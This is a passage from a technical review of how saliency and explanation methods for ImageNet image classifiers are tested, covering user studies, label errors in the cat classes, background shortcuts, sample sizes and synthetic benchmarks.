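On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so maps that explained the classifier helped no more than a map that ignored it. Similar photographs did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the prominent-object map. On dog images, similar photographs and extremal perturbation both made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. People who saw these explanations accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect. People could already see that the animal was a dog without an explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the heatmaps often covered much of its body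 without showing which feature mattered.

These results weight correct and incorrect labels very differently from normal use, where most labels are correct. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs. They compared people's accuracy with that of a rule that accepts a label if the classifier's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence score 84.8%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. Much of the gain from heatmaps probably came from accepting correct labels. On easy photographs with correct labels, people with Grad-CAM were right 98.0% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence score 92.2%. Grad-CAM didn't help people notice when a label was wrong.

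For dogs, people with only the confidence score or with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule (76.5% compared with 81.1%). People who saw similar photographs did slightly better than the rule, at 82.9%, although they had done badly in the balanced test. They tended to accept labels, which is a good strategy when most labels are correct.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people did badly on dogs because few of them are dog experts. Their own check gives this only limited support. Among people who saw only the confidence score, accuracy was 61.9% for breeds they said they knew and 61.6% for the others. However, people who say they know a breed may not be able to tell it from a similar one, and the study didn't test dog experts. It also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were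 right 68.0% of the time, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Do localisation scores predict whether a map helps?

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy on the 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset with three scores for how well a map matches the object's bounding box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for the overlap between the map and the box, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of the overlap score. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

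The design of the comparison may have kept these correlations low. Only about two people saw each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy for each combination was usually 0, 50 or 100%, a very noisy measure. The correct answer was also always "yes", so the comparison can't show whether better localisation helps people notice mistakes.

*HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues, avoided the second problem with a different task. The researchers showed people four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and asked which class was correct. They hid the class names, so people had to rely on the maps. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's own prediction was correct, people chose correctly 51.2% of the time on ImageNet and 71.2% on photographs of birds. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 30.0% and 26.4%. Here too, people's choices had no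 meaningful relationship to the localisation scores.

People did better on birds, which is surprising because the species look alike. But the two tests used different networks, and people may have picked the map that covered the bird most neatly, which doesn't require knowing what separates the species. A convincing map is also a poor sign that the label is correct. In another task, Kim and colleagues showed people one prediction with its Grad-CAM map, and people believed 67.2% of the wrong predictions for birds and 55.2% of those for ImageNet.

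### Showing which details match

A later study tried to show people the details that a heatmap leaves out. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that compare a photograph with training photographs patch by patch. The classifiers work in three steps:

1. Find the 50 training photographs that are most similar overall.
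2. Rank them again by the five pairs of patches that match best.
3. Predict the most common class among the top 20.

The explanation shows at most five training photographs from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. For a bird, a pair of boxes might link two beaks or two striped bellies. The two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, differ in how they find and score the matches.

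The researchers tested 354 people on ImageNet and 355 on the bird photographs in CUB, with about 60 people using each method on each dataset. As in the 2021 study, participants decided whether a label was correct. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 75.8% | 64.8% |
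| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |

The best evidence comes from comparing each classifier with and without boxes, because both groups saw the same kind of training photographs. The boxes raised accuracy by about four percentage points on birds but made no significant difference on ImageNet. This fits the idea that fine details matter more when classes are similar. Comparisons between different classifiers are less certain, because each group judged a different set of photographs and predictions.

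The boxes also seem to have made people more critical. On birds, people using CHM-Corr rejected 53.5% of its wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for the ResNet-50 and 33.2% for the classifier explained by similar photographs alone. But they also accepted fewer of the correct labels (86.0%, compared with 89.9% for the ResNet-50). Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that some boxes made people doubt the label by showing matches on the background or on unhelpful patches.

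These classifiers base their predictions on the patches they show, whereas a relevance map is an estimate, made afterwards, of which parts of the image an ordinary network used. The study therefore supports showing matching details, but it doesn't establish that a relevance map for a ResNet-50 can find them.

### Using cats for these tests

The 13 classes in ImageNet-cats form 78 pairs, ranging from easy ones such as lion and Siamese cat to difficult ones such as leopard and jaguar or tabby and tiger cat. A tester could check whether a method that works on the easy pairs still works on the difficult ones. The range would also be useful in user studies, because most people can tell a lion from a tiger but far fewer can tell a leopard from a jaguar. Researchers could therefore vary how well participants know the difference while keeping the subject much the same, which is hard to do by comparing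 all of ImageNet with 120 breeds of dog.

The pairs would also allow a simple test of contrastive maps. The tester covers the pixels that the map marks as evidence for "leopard" over "jaguar" and measures the change in two differences, the leopard score minus the jaguar score and the leopard score minus the score for an unrelated class such as sports car. If the map marks what distinguishes the two cats, the first difference should fall much further than the second. If both fall equally, the map probably just marks the animal. Covering pixels still produces unnatural photographs, but this affects both differences, so some of the effect should cancel out.

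ImageNet-cats does not record which features separate the species. If a contrastive map marks a leopard's flank, the network may have used the rosettes, the colour of the coat or the shape of the body. All three occupy the same pixels, so a map of locations cannot show which one the network used. Marking the rosettes by hand would show whether the map falls on a feature that zoologists use, but the network might rely on the background instead, as with the lynx in the snow.

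## How do faults in ImageNet's labels and images affect the tests?

Comparing "tabby" with "tiger cat" only makes sense if the photographs match their labels. Deng and colleagues' checkers had found 99.7% of the labels correct in a sample of the full collection. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong.

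### Wrong, missing and overlapping labels

Volkov and colleagues allowed a photograph to have several labels, one for each class, out of the 1,000, that a viewer would notice at once. The table uses their published group sizes to compare their labels with the original ones.

| ImageNet classes in the photograph | Original label | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
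| One | Wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several | One of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several | None of them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | Wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Most explanation tests assume that each photograph shows only one class and is labelled correctly, but this is true of only 57% of the photographs. In another 31%, the label is correct but incomplete. For example, one photograph labelled "barbershop" also shows a television and a wall clock. A network that predicts "television" has recognised an object in the photograph, but a test that uses the original labels counts the prediction as wrong.

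Other audits give different rates, partly because their rules differed. Earlier estimates of the share of photographs with several valid labels range from 11.0% to 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%, probably because they at first asked annotators to label every object they could find.

The best-known corrections are the ReaL labels, which Beyer and colleagues made in 2020. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), the original label was kept if six networks all agreed with it, which settled about half of the photographs. Five people reviewed the rest. About 15% of the photographs have several ReaL labels, and about 6% were too ambiguous to get any. The first step saved a lot of work, but it would have missed any labelling mistake that all six networks had learned.

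*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) criticizes people for often trusting test labels even when they know that the training labels contain errors. According to Kisel and colleagues, the paper estimates that about 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. They also compared four audits and found that 57.2% of the photographs were in more than one audit, but the audits agreed on the label for only 33% of the whole set. The error rate is therefore unsettled, and any corrected set reflects the rules of the people who made it.

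Some ImageNet classes overlap by definition. The organisers intended no class to contain another, but every bathtub is also a "tub". Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes with problems of this kind, including near-synonyms and things that nearly always appear together. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) found in *Bugs in the Data* that 11.9% of ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes overlapped with another class. Overlap can make a test of class sensitivity misleading, because a faithful map should hardly change when a tester switches the target from "laptop" to "notebook computer".

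### Tigers among the tiger cats

The clearest faults in ImageNet-cats are in the "tiger cat" class, which should contain domestic cats with striped coats. Kisel and colleagues found that tigers make up a significant part of the class in both the training and validation photographs. They estimated the number of tigers by classifying the training photographs with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

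| OpenCLIP's prediction | Labelled "tabby" | Labelled "tiger cat" | Labelled "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiger cat | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Tiger | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Another class | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

OpenCLIP's predictions matched the label for 99.2% of the photographs in the "tiger" class, so its estimate that 23.8% of the photographs in the "tiger cat" class show tigers is credible. That would be about 300 of the roughly 1,300 training photographs. Kisel and colleagues give no count for the 50 validation photographs.

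Many cats fit WordNet's definitions of both "tabby" (a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black) and "tiger cat" (a cat with a striped coat), so the 57.2% of "tiger cat" photographs that OpenCLIP classified as tabbies isn't an error rate. The "tiger cat" class also includes some small wild cats from Central and South America that share the name. Ambiguous search terms may have caused a similar problem in the "lynx" class, where *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) reports finding Blue Lynx Ragdolls, which are domestic cats.

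Less is known about the other wild cats. Luccioni and Rolnick had experts check 13,450 validation photographs of wild animals and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. They left out domestic breeds and gave no separate figures for cats. None of the eight wild cats is among their ten worst classes, but the tenth worst has 60% wrong labels, so this rules out only error rates above 60%.

There is some evidence that labels are less reliable in narrow classes, which tests of fine detail depend on. Luccioni and Rolnick found wrong labels on 15.5% of photographs in classes that name a single species, compared with 9.2% in broader classes. Kisel and colleagues chose four classes from the weasel family to illustrate the problem and asked an expert to check them. The labels were right for 68% of the photographs in the mink class, 44% in the weasel class, 32% in the polecat class and only 2% in the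 black-footed ferret class, where most of the photographs showed domestic ferrets.

The faults also affect Oramas and colleagues' method, which selects filters that predict the labels. If about 300 tigers are labelled "tiger cat" and 1,300 are labelled "tiger", then 19% of the tigers are in the "tiger cat" class, whereas the average class contains 7.7% of the images in the 13 classes. A filter that responds to tigers could therefore get a positive weight for a class that is supposed to contain domestic cats, especially since little else separates "tiger cat" from "tabby".

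For the same reason, the question "Why tabby and not tiger cat?" may have no meaningful answer. A tester could remove the images of tigers and wild cats from the tabby and tiger cat classes and then merge the two, which would leave 12 classes and 66 pairs.

### The labelled class or the predicted class

A wrong label does the most damage when a test explains the labelled class. Suppose a photograph of a tiger has the label "tiger cat", and the network gives "tiger" a score of 6, "tiger cat" a score of 2 and everything else far less. The probability of "tiger cat" is then:

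1 / (1 + e^(6 − 2)) ≈ 0.018

A deletion test for "tiger cat" starts at this value. If the probability stays low, the area under the curve will be tiny and almost any map will get an excellent score. But the probability can also rise. If removing the stripes lowers the score for "tiger" to 3 and the score for "tiger cat" to 1.5, the probability becomes:

1 / (1 + e^(3 − 1.5)) ≈ 0.18

The evidence for "tiger cat" has decreased, but its probability is ten times as high because the evidence for "tiger" decreased more. The deletion test then penalises a map that correctly ranked the stripes first. A localisation test might not reveal the fault. The worker presumably drew the box around the tiger, so a map that marks the animal would pass whether it explained "tiger" or "tiger cat".

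A network trained on hundreds of tigers labelled "tiger cat" may have learned to treat their stripes as evidence for that label, even though the photographs contain no tiger cat. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) reports a case of the opposite in GoogLeNet. Its tool groups patches from photographs with the same label into "concepts" and estimates how each one influences the class. The concept with the most negative influence on "tiger cat" was a pattern of tiger stripes. A faithful map of a mislabelled tiger might therefore show its stripes as evidence against the label, and a test that discards negative relevance would ignore them.

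Most of the other "tiger cat" concepts looked like random patches. *ConceptExplainer* takes this as a sign that GoogLeNet had not learned a sensible concept of the class. But the patches came from photographs selected by label, so the mixture of animals in those photographs could also explain the result. VITAL also selects its references by label. At OpenCLIP's rate, about 12 of VITAL's 50 references for "tiger cat" would be tigers. Görgün and colleagues' experiment with contaminated references suggests that this is enough to make the resulting image harder to recognise.

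Explaining the predicted class rather than the labelled one avoids asking an explanation method for evidence the network may not have found. Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the labelled class, while Nguyen and colleagues showed people explanations for the predicted class in their study of matching patches.

The label still determined whether participants in that study were right to accept or reject a prediction, so Nguyen and colleagues used ReaL labels on ImageNet and excluded photographs that had none. They also excluded greyscale and low-resolution photographs and those with a duplicate in the training set, which left 44,424. Their ResNet-50 was right 76.13% of the time by the original labels and 83.04% by the ReaL labels, although some of the difference may come from leaving out ambiguous photographs.

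Duplicates are a particular problem for explanations that show similar training photographs. Kisel and colleagues counted 797 validation photographs with an identical copy in the training set, always under a different label. If these photographs had not been excluded, a participant could have seen the same picture shown as an example of another class.

For a test of faithfulness, the predicted class is a better default to explain than the labelled class. However, this makes networks harder to compare, because two networks may predict different classes for the same photograph. Many testers avoid this problem by using only photographs whose label and prediction agree. This removes mislabelled tigers unless the network has learned the mistake, but it also removes correctly labelled photographs that the network misclassifies.

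Some of those supposed errors are correct predictions. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every remaining prediction counted as a mistake for a few of the best networks on photographs with multiple labels, and found that nearly half were correct (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022). Checking disagreements by hand would therefore be better than discarding them all.

### Backgrounds and other real shortcuts

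Even if every label were correct, networks could still rely on the background. Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the photographs from five classes of fish. Many of these photographs show someone holding the fish out of the water, so a network could learn to treat hands as evidence for these fish.

*Noise or Signal* (2020) measured the use of backgrounds on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine classes. Networks trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time, while guessing would be right 11% of the time. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class, but this doesn't establish that a network trained on whole photographs uses it. To test that, the researchers put objects on new backgrounds and calculated:

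background gap = accuracy on backgrounds from the same class − accuracy on random backgrounds

Both sets of pictures contain edited objects, so the effects of editing should largely cancel out. If a network is right 85% of the time on backgrounds from the same class and 75% on random ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. The study found that backgrounds can cause networks to misclassify objects, especially backgrounds from a different class.

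More recent networks can also use backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on all 1,000 classes, using pictures with the object missing. Every model did better than chance, and models from the BEiT and ConvNeXt families did best. A random guess is right only 0.1% of the time, so beating chance shows only that the models can get some information about the class without seeing the object.

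Volkov and colleagues cropped photographs to the largest labelled object, and the accuracy of four supervised networks fell by 8.7 to 11.0 percentage points. Removing the surroundings probably caused some of this loss, but cropping also changes the object's size in the picture, and the largest object may not be the one the network had recognised.

This reliance on backgrounds is a defect for localisation tests, because a faithful map can lose points for marking the background. But it also makes ImageNet a more useful test set, because if networks relied only on the labelled object, a method that simply outlined objects would look faithful. Networks trained on ImageNet also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, and finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use explanations.

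It is hard to know when a network used a shortcut. The background gap is an average over many pictures, so it doesn't show whether snow mattered in one photograph of a lynx. To test this, one could paste the lynx onto several other backgrounds and measure how far the network's lynx score falls. If the score falls a long way whenever the snow is missing, a faithful map of the original photograph should give the snow considerable relevance. The pasted pictures would be somewhat unnatural, but they would provide evidence about the background that did not come from the map.

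Even then, the background may not be a shortcut, because a network can use it to correct for lighting, as Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) point out in *XAI-TRIS*. Suppose a patch of fur has brightness a + L, where a depends on the animal and L on the light, and the wall behind it has brightness L. Although the wall carries no information about the class, the network can subtract its brightness from the fur's to get a.

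Clark and colleagues call this kind of feature a suppressor variable. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so they consider a map wrong if it marks a suppressor. But if faithfulness means showing what the network uses, marking the wall is correct. A tester has to choose between these definitions before scoring relevance on the background.

Wrong labels can also give explanation methods a real error to find. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) describes a tool that plots photographs by how strongly they activate a network's filters. In the late layers of Inception v3, 50 photographs labelled "tiger cat" formed two clusters, one of which contained tigers. The tool also separated bison in cold surroundings from bison in hot ones, which suggests that the network responded to the setting.

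Finding the tigers is a fairly easy test, since anyone who looked through the 50 photographs would notice them. *ConceptExplainer* also found 11 "tiger cat" photographs that appeared to show tigers, but it found them in an ordinary table comparing labels with predictions. An explanation method would be more convincing if it found faults that these simpler checks miss.

### Repairs and what they leave undone

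Volkov and colleagues' new annotations, called ReImageNet, are the most complete repair so far. They include boxes for all the ImageNet classes a viewer would notice at once, so a tester could run the pointing game for several classes in the same photograph. They also mark objects that people can identify only by reading text. A map that ignores this text isn't necessarily wrong, because the model may have used other clues. EfficientNetV2, which was not trained to connect images with language, correctly classified 82% of the 284 such photographs that have a single label.

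ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so networks trained on the original labels still learn from the mislabelled tigers, and methods that take reference images from the training set still show them. The boxes also have a moderate margin around each object, which makes a random map more likely to land inside. A tester can only leave out the 1,886 photographs that contain no ImageNet class or use them to ask a different question.

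The animal classes remain the hardest to correct. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes new labels for 625 classes, which mostly exclude animals that only an expert could identify. ReImageNet includes these animals, but its annotators were not wildlife experts and relied on online references. Trained experts reviewed an earlier set of labels, but according to TensorFlow's description, that set covers only 20,000 validation photographs. Anyone using ImageNet-cats for fine-grained tests should therefore have a cat expert check its 650 test photographs.

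Test sets related to ImageNet also have label errors. Volkov and colleagues looked at six sets based on ImageNet's images or classes, using only pictures for which two strong models gave the same answer. They estimated error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as on comparable ImageNet photographs. These estimates are rough because they rely on the two models behaving the same way on every set.

New labels also leave questions about rights and privacy unresolved. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* requires users to review conditions before accessing the photographs. Analytics India Magazine notes that a Creative Commons licence addresses copyright but not consent to use a picture for training. These questions affect research on explanations because published heatmaps are often laid over the original photographs.

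In 2021, some of ImageNet's creators proposed a version with blurred faces, and Luccioni and Rolnick report that the blurring did not affect model performance. The explanations could still change, because a network that can no longer use a face may predict the same label from other parts of the image. Researchers who switch to the blurred version would need to rerun older explanation methods on it before comparing scores.

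## How many images are enough, and which ones?

Many tests of explanation methods use only some of the 50,000 validation photographs, because making and scoring maps for all of them can take days of computing. Using fewer photographs makes the scores less precise, and choosing them selectively can make a method look better than it would in normal use.

### The cost of a full test

The cost of RISE is easy to count. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover a photograph with thousands of random masks and record the class probability for each masked copy. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid in which every cell is equally likely to be open or closed. They enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, which softens its edges, and shift it by a random amount. The relevance of pixel p is then:

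S(p) = Σ f(I∘M_i) · M_i(p) / (N · E[M])

Here f(I∘M_i) is the probability of the target class under mask i, M_i(p) is how visible pixel p is under that mask, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average visibility, which is 0.5. A pixel scores highly if the target class's probability tends to stay high when the pixel is visible.

A 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, possible patterns, so a few thousand masks give only an estimate. Halving the random error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and call the method "heavy in computation". Researchers still use similar numbers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, reports using 4,000.

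With 8,000 masks per photograph, explaining all 50,000 validation photographs takes 400 million forward passes (runs of an image through the network). Explaining the 650 test photographs in ImageNet-cats takes 5.2 million. At 1,000 images a second, the full validation set takes 4.6 days and the ImageNet-cats test set takes 87 minutes.

Methods that search for the best mask also need a lot of computation. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) adjust a mask in 2,000 steps for each image to find a small area that preserves the network's output. The full validation set would take 100 million steps, and each step also needs a backward pass to work out how to change the mask.

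For a fast method such as Grad-CAM, scoring the map takes more computation than making it. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing 224 at a time takes 224 steps. Deletion and insertion together need about 450 forward passes per photograph, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

Stability scores can take even longer to calculate, because the tester has to remake the map for several altered copies of each photograph. Stassin and colleagues took about 22 hours to calculate one such score for one method, with five jobs running in parallel, presumably on their usual 2,000 photographs. At that rate, the full validation set would take about 23 days and ImageNet-cats about seven hours.

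### How precise is the score?

Suppose a method passes a yes-or-no test, such as the pointing game, on a share p of n randomly chosen photographs. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table gives the margin for a measured accuracy of 80%, along with the cost of running RISE with 8,000 masks.

| Photographs | Number | Forward passes for RISE | Margin, percentage points |
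|---|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | 50,000 | 400 million | ±0.35 |
| Random sample | 5,000 | 40 million | ±1.1 |
| Random sample | 2,000 | 16 million | ±1.8 |
| ImageNet-cats | 650 | 5.2 million | ±3.1 |
| One class | 50 | 400,000 | ±11 |

ImageNet-cats is large enough to distinguish a method that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60%. It is much less useful for questions about a single class of cat, because 50 photographs of Siamese cats give a margin of error of 11 points either way. The training set has about 1,300 more Siamese photographs, but the network was trained on them.

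Scores such as deletion usually have narrower margins, because an area that can take any value between 0 and 1 varies less than a series of hits and misses with the same average. But published margins don't always cover the choice of photographs. Petsiuk and colleagues give RISE's deletion score on ResNet-50 as 0.1076 ± 0.0005, where the second number is the standard deviation over three runs. That measures variation from the random masks, but not how much the score would change with other photographs. On VGG16, RISE beat LIME, another method that alters the image, by only 0.0034 on deletion, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.0025.

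### Comparing methods on the same photographs

Testers usually want to know which of two methods is better. They can find out with fewer photographs if they test both methods on the same ones, because a difficult photograph then lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

Suppose method A hits the object in 520 of the 650 cat photographs and method B hits it in 507, a difference of two percentage points. If each method had its own random sample of 650, the margin on the difference would be about ±4.4 points, so B might be better. Now suppose they used the same photographs, and both hit the object in 497, only A in 23, only B in 10 and neither in 120. Only the 33 photographs on which they disagree affect the comparison, and the margin shrinks to about ±1.7 points, so the data narrowly favour A.

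When the difference is small, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(q/n), where q is the share of photographs on which the methods disagree and n is the number of photographs. A margin of one point takes about 1,900 photographs if the methods disagree on 5% of them, and about 7,700 if they disagree on 20%. A sample of 2,000 is therefore enough to compare two methods to within about a point only if they disagree on about 5% of the photographs or fewer.

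To check whether a ranking holds from one photograph to the next, Fresz and colleagues borrow a measure from psychological testing. They rank the methods separately on each image and calculate how well the rankings agree:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If the rankings disagree half as much as expected by chance, α is 0.5. Using more images gives a better estimate of α but doesn't make the rankings agree. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) also used measures from psychological testing and found that scores for individual maps can be unreliable. They warn that this can make the resulting rankings of methods untrustworthy.

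These margins also apply only to more photographs of the same kind, tested with the same network. Adding more cats to the 650 wouldn't show how a method would do on castles. Testers also can't calculate a margin for other networks from a sample of one. In Nishankar and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM's pointing game score varied by up to 45 percentage points between networks, far more than any margin in the table. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* criticises many studies for using few datasets and network designs, although both affect how well explanation methods perform.

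### Choosing the photographs

Stassin and colleagues chose their 2,000 ImageNet photographs at random. A sample of this size contains two photographs per class on average, but about 130 of the 1,000 classes will have none. *There is More to Attention* (2025) reports using 5,000 random photographs, which would miss only about five classes. Drawing the same number from every class would avoid these gaps.

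A random sample includes the network's mistakes in their usual proportion. By the original labels, a ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of the validation photographs, or roughly 480 in a sample of 2,000. Correct predictions outnumber mistakes about three to one, so an average over the whole sample can hide how well an explanation method performs on the mistakes. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would need no extra computing.

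Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, were much more selective. They kept a photograph only if a VGG-19 classified it correctly and it had exactly one bounding box, covering less than half of the image. This left 12,525 photographs, a quarter of the validation set.

Lucas and colleagues required correct predictions to test the explanation method and not the network. But this also excluded every image the network misclassified, and it may have favoured their own method, RSI-Grad-CAM. That method is meant to fix a weakness of Grad-CAM, whose gradients can shrink almost to zero when the network is nearly certain. The researchers say the two methods differ most noticeably in these cases. Since networks tend to be more confident when they are right, the filter probably increased the share of photographs on which the network was nearly certain.

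The single-box rule was meant to exclude photographs with several objects or categories. It removes those with several objects of the labelled class, but a photograph with one box can still show other classes, because those have no boxes. The size limit makes sense for localisation tests, where a large object is easy to hit. However, Lucas and colleagues used the same photographs to measure average drop and increase in confidence, which don't involve boxes. For these scores, the limit excludes close-ups, such as a cat's face that fills the picture, with no obvious benefit.

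Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017), in *Network Analysis for Explanation*, selected photographs to build explanations, not to test them. They looked for features that respond often to a class and also to the photograph being explained, then attached descriptions written by people. To find the features, they used the 100 training photographs per class for which the network gave the correct class the highest probability. This selection could easily miss features that appear mostly in difficult photographs, such as those of partly hidden animals.

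They also merged ImageNet's classes into 32 groups, because people find it hard to tell 1,000 classes apart. A tabby then belongs to the "feline" group, and its explanation lists leopard patterns, fur and two-tone colouring, which would also fit many of the other cats. Merging makes explanations easier to read but hides whether the network can distinguish a tabby from a tiger cat.

Three of Kuwajima and Tanaka's six examples are explanations of wrong predictions. In one, the network mistook a bird on a roof for a snake, apparently because the edges of the tiles formed wavy lines. In another, it predicted "cassette player" for a photograph labelled "analog clock" that actually shows an oscilloscope, so the explanation helped reveal a possible labelling mistake. Petsiuk and colleagues begin their paper with a similar case, in which a network mistook a black sheep for a cow, perhaps because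 it had seen few black sheep in training.

A test that uses only correct or confident predictions leaves out cases like these, where explanations may matter most. A few examples can't make up for this, especially since the explanations of mistakes that Kuwajima and Tanaka chose were ones they found convincing.

### Testing only on cats

Using ImageNet-cats instead of the full validation set reduces the number of photographs by a factor of 77. But 650 photographs drawn at random from all of ImageNet would take as much work and give the same margin of error, while covering about 480 classes. Cats are worth choosing because their faces and coats are easy to recognise in an explanation, and because the classes are similar enough to test whether a method finds fine details.

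The disadvantage of using only cats is that the subset can't show how well a method works on thin objects such as bannisters, or on scenes such as coasts that have no single main object. Using only cats also limits tests that change the target class. When Oramas and colleagues switched the target from tabby to jaguar, the heatmap marked only features that the two cats share. Any other cat class would also share some features with a tabby, so there is nearly always something plausible for a method to mark. With "teapot" as the target, there might be nothing relevant in the photograph, and the test would show whether the method marks the cat anyway.

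Oramas and colleagues fine-tuned their network on the cat subset, which makes their results harder to compare with those from full ImageNet. A tester could instead explain the original 1,000-class network's predictions for the 650 cat photographs and for 650 photographs from other classes. Any difference between the two sets of results would then come from the photographs, not the training.

### A benchmark that runs in minutes

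In *SVEA*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis (2021) propose running the first tests without photographs. Their benchmark uses MNIST-1D, a set of 5,000 artificial signals of 40 points each. Each signal contains a 12-point pattern that represents a digit and has been shifted, distorted and mixed with noise. The network to be explained has only 13,960 parameters and classifies 87.7% of the test signals correctly.

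For each signal, the benchmark cuts out a window of 12 points around the point the explanation method marks as most relevant. It then trains a linear classifier on these windows. A linear classifier trained on the full signals is right only 29.7% of the time, because the patterns appear at different positions in different signals. If the explanation method finds the pattern reliably, the patterns line up across the windows and accuracy rises. Training the linear classifier takes 17.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

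The table shows some of the results. The drop is the fall in the original network's confidence when it receives only the window.

| Method | Accuracy of the linear classifier (higher is better) | Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 66.4% | 7.64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.1% | 9.85% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 59.0% | 17.81% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.6% | 26.18% |
| Raw gradients | 32.7% | 29.54% |

Such a small benchmark lets students and researchers without powerful computers repeat every experiment and find obvious problems before moving on to photographs. It also makes retraining practical. But like ROAR's, its accuracy score comes from a newly trained classifier rather than the network being explained.

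The main objection is that the ranking may not hold for large networks and photographs, as Sattarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. They expect Integrated Gradients to produce very sparse maps of photographs, and RISE to spread relevance across the whole picture. RISE is also extremely slow on photographs. The benchmark can't measure this because every method runs quickly on 40 points.

Vandersmissen and Oramas's results on ImageNet support this objection. Integrated Gradients had a far worse average drop than Grad-CAM there, the reverse of their order on the small benchmark, although the two studies calculated the drop differently. The small benchmark could mislead researchers even as a first filter, because anyone who kept only methods with more than 50% accuracy would discard Grad-CAM before trying it on a photograph.

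## What can artificial images settle that ImageNet cannot?

Benchmarks like *SVEA* use artificial data to save computing time. Unlike with ImageNet's photographs, a tester also knows where the evidence is before looking at any explanation, because whoever makes the images decides which feature separates the classes.

### Flowers with one changed part

Oramas and colleagues made an8Flower because they were dissatisfied with other ways of testing explanations. They considered user studies subjective and thought scoring explanations on another task, such as finding objects, would push researchers to build methods that are good at that task.

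They started with the "eggplant" model that comes with Anim8or, a 3D modelling program, and changed one feature at a time to create three sets of classes:

- In the six-class set, the flower has one of six colours.
- In the 12-class set, one of the same six colours appears on either the flower or the stem.
- In the two-class set, the plant has balls on the flower or thorns on the stem.

For each class, they rendered the plant from 40 angles, cut five crops from each picture and rotated each crop by five angles, which gave 1,000 images. Because they had chosen which part to change, they could also make a mask of it for every image.

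To score a heatmap, they keep only the pixels above a threshold and calculate their intersection over union (IoU) with the mask. They repeat this at different thresholds and measure the area under the resulting curve. Suppose the mask covers 100 pixels. A low threshold might keep 400 pixels, including the whole mask, for an IoU of 100/400 = 0.25. A higher threshold might keep 100 pixels, 60 of them in the mask, for an IoU of 60/140 = 0.43. A very high threshold might keep 20 pixels, all in the mask, for an IoU of 20/100 = 0.20. Only a map with equally high relevance all over the mask and none elsewhere would score close to 100%, so a low score doesn't always mean that a method marked the wrong part.

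The table shows the scores that Oramas and colleagues report, in percent, with the variation over five splits of the data.

| Method | Six classes | 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| VEBI, their own method | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |
| Guided backpropagation | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 ± 0.61 | 19.4 ± 0.34 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 ± 0.65 | 19.7 ± 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |
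| Enlarged response grids | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 ± 0.57 | 14.6 ± 0.12 |
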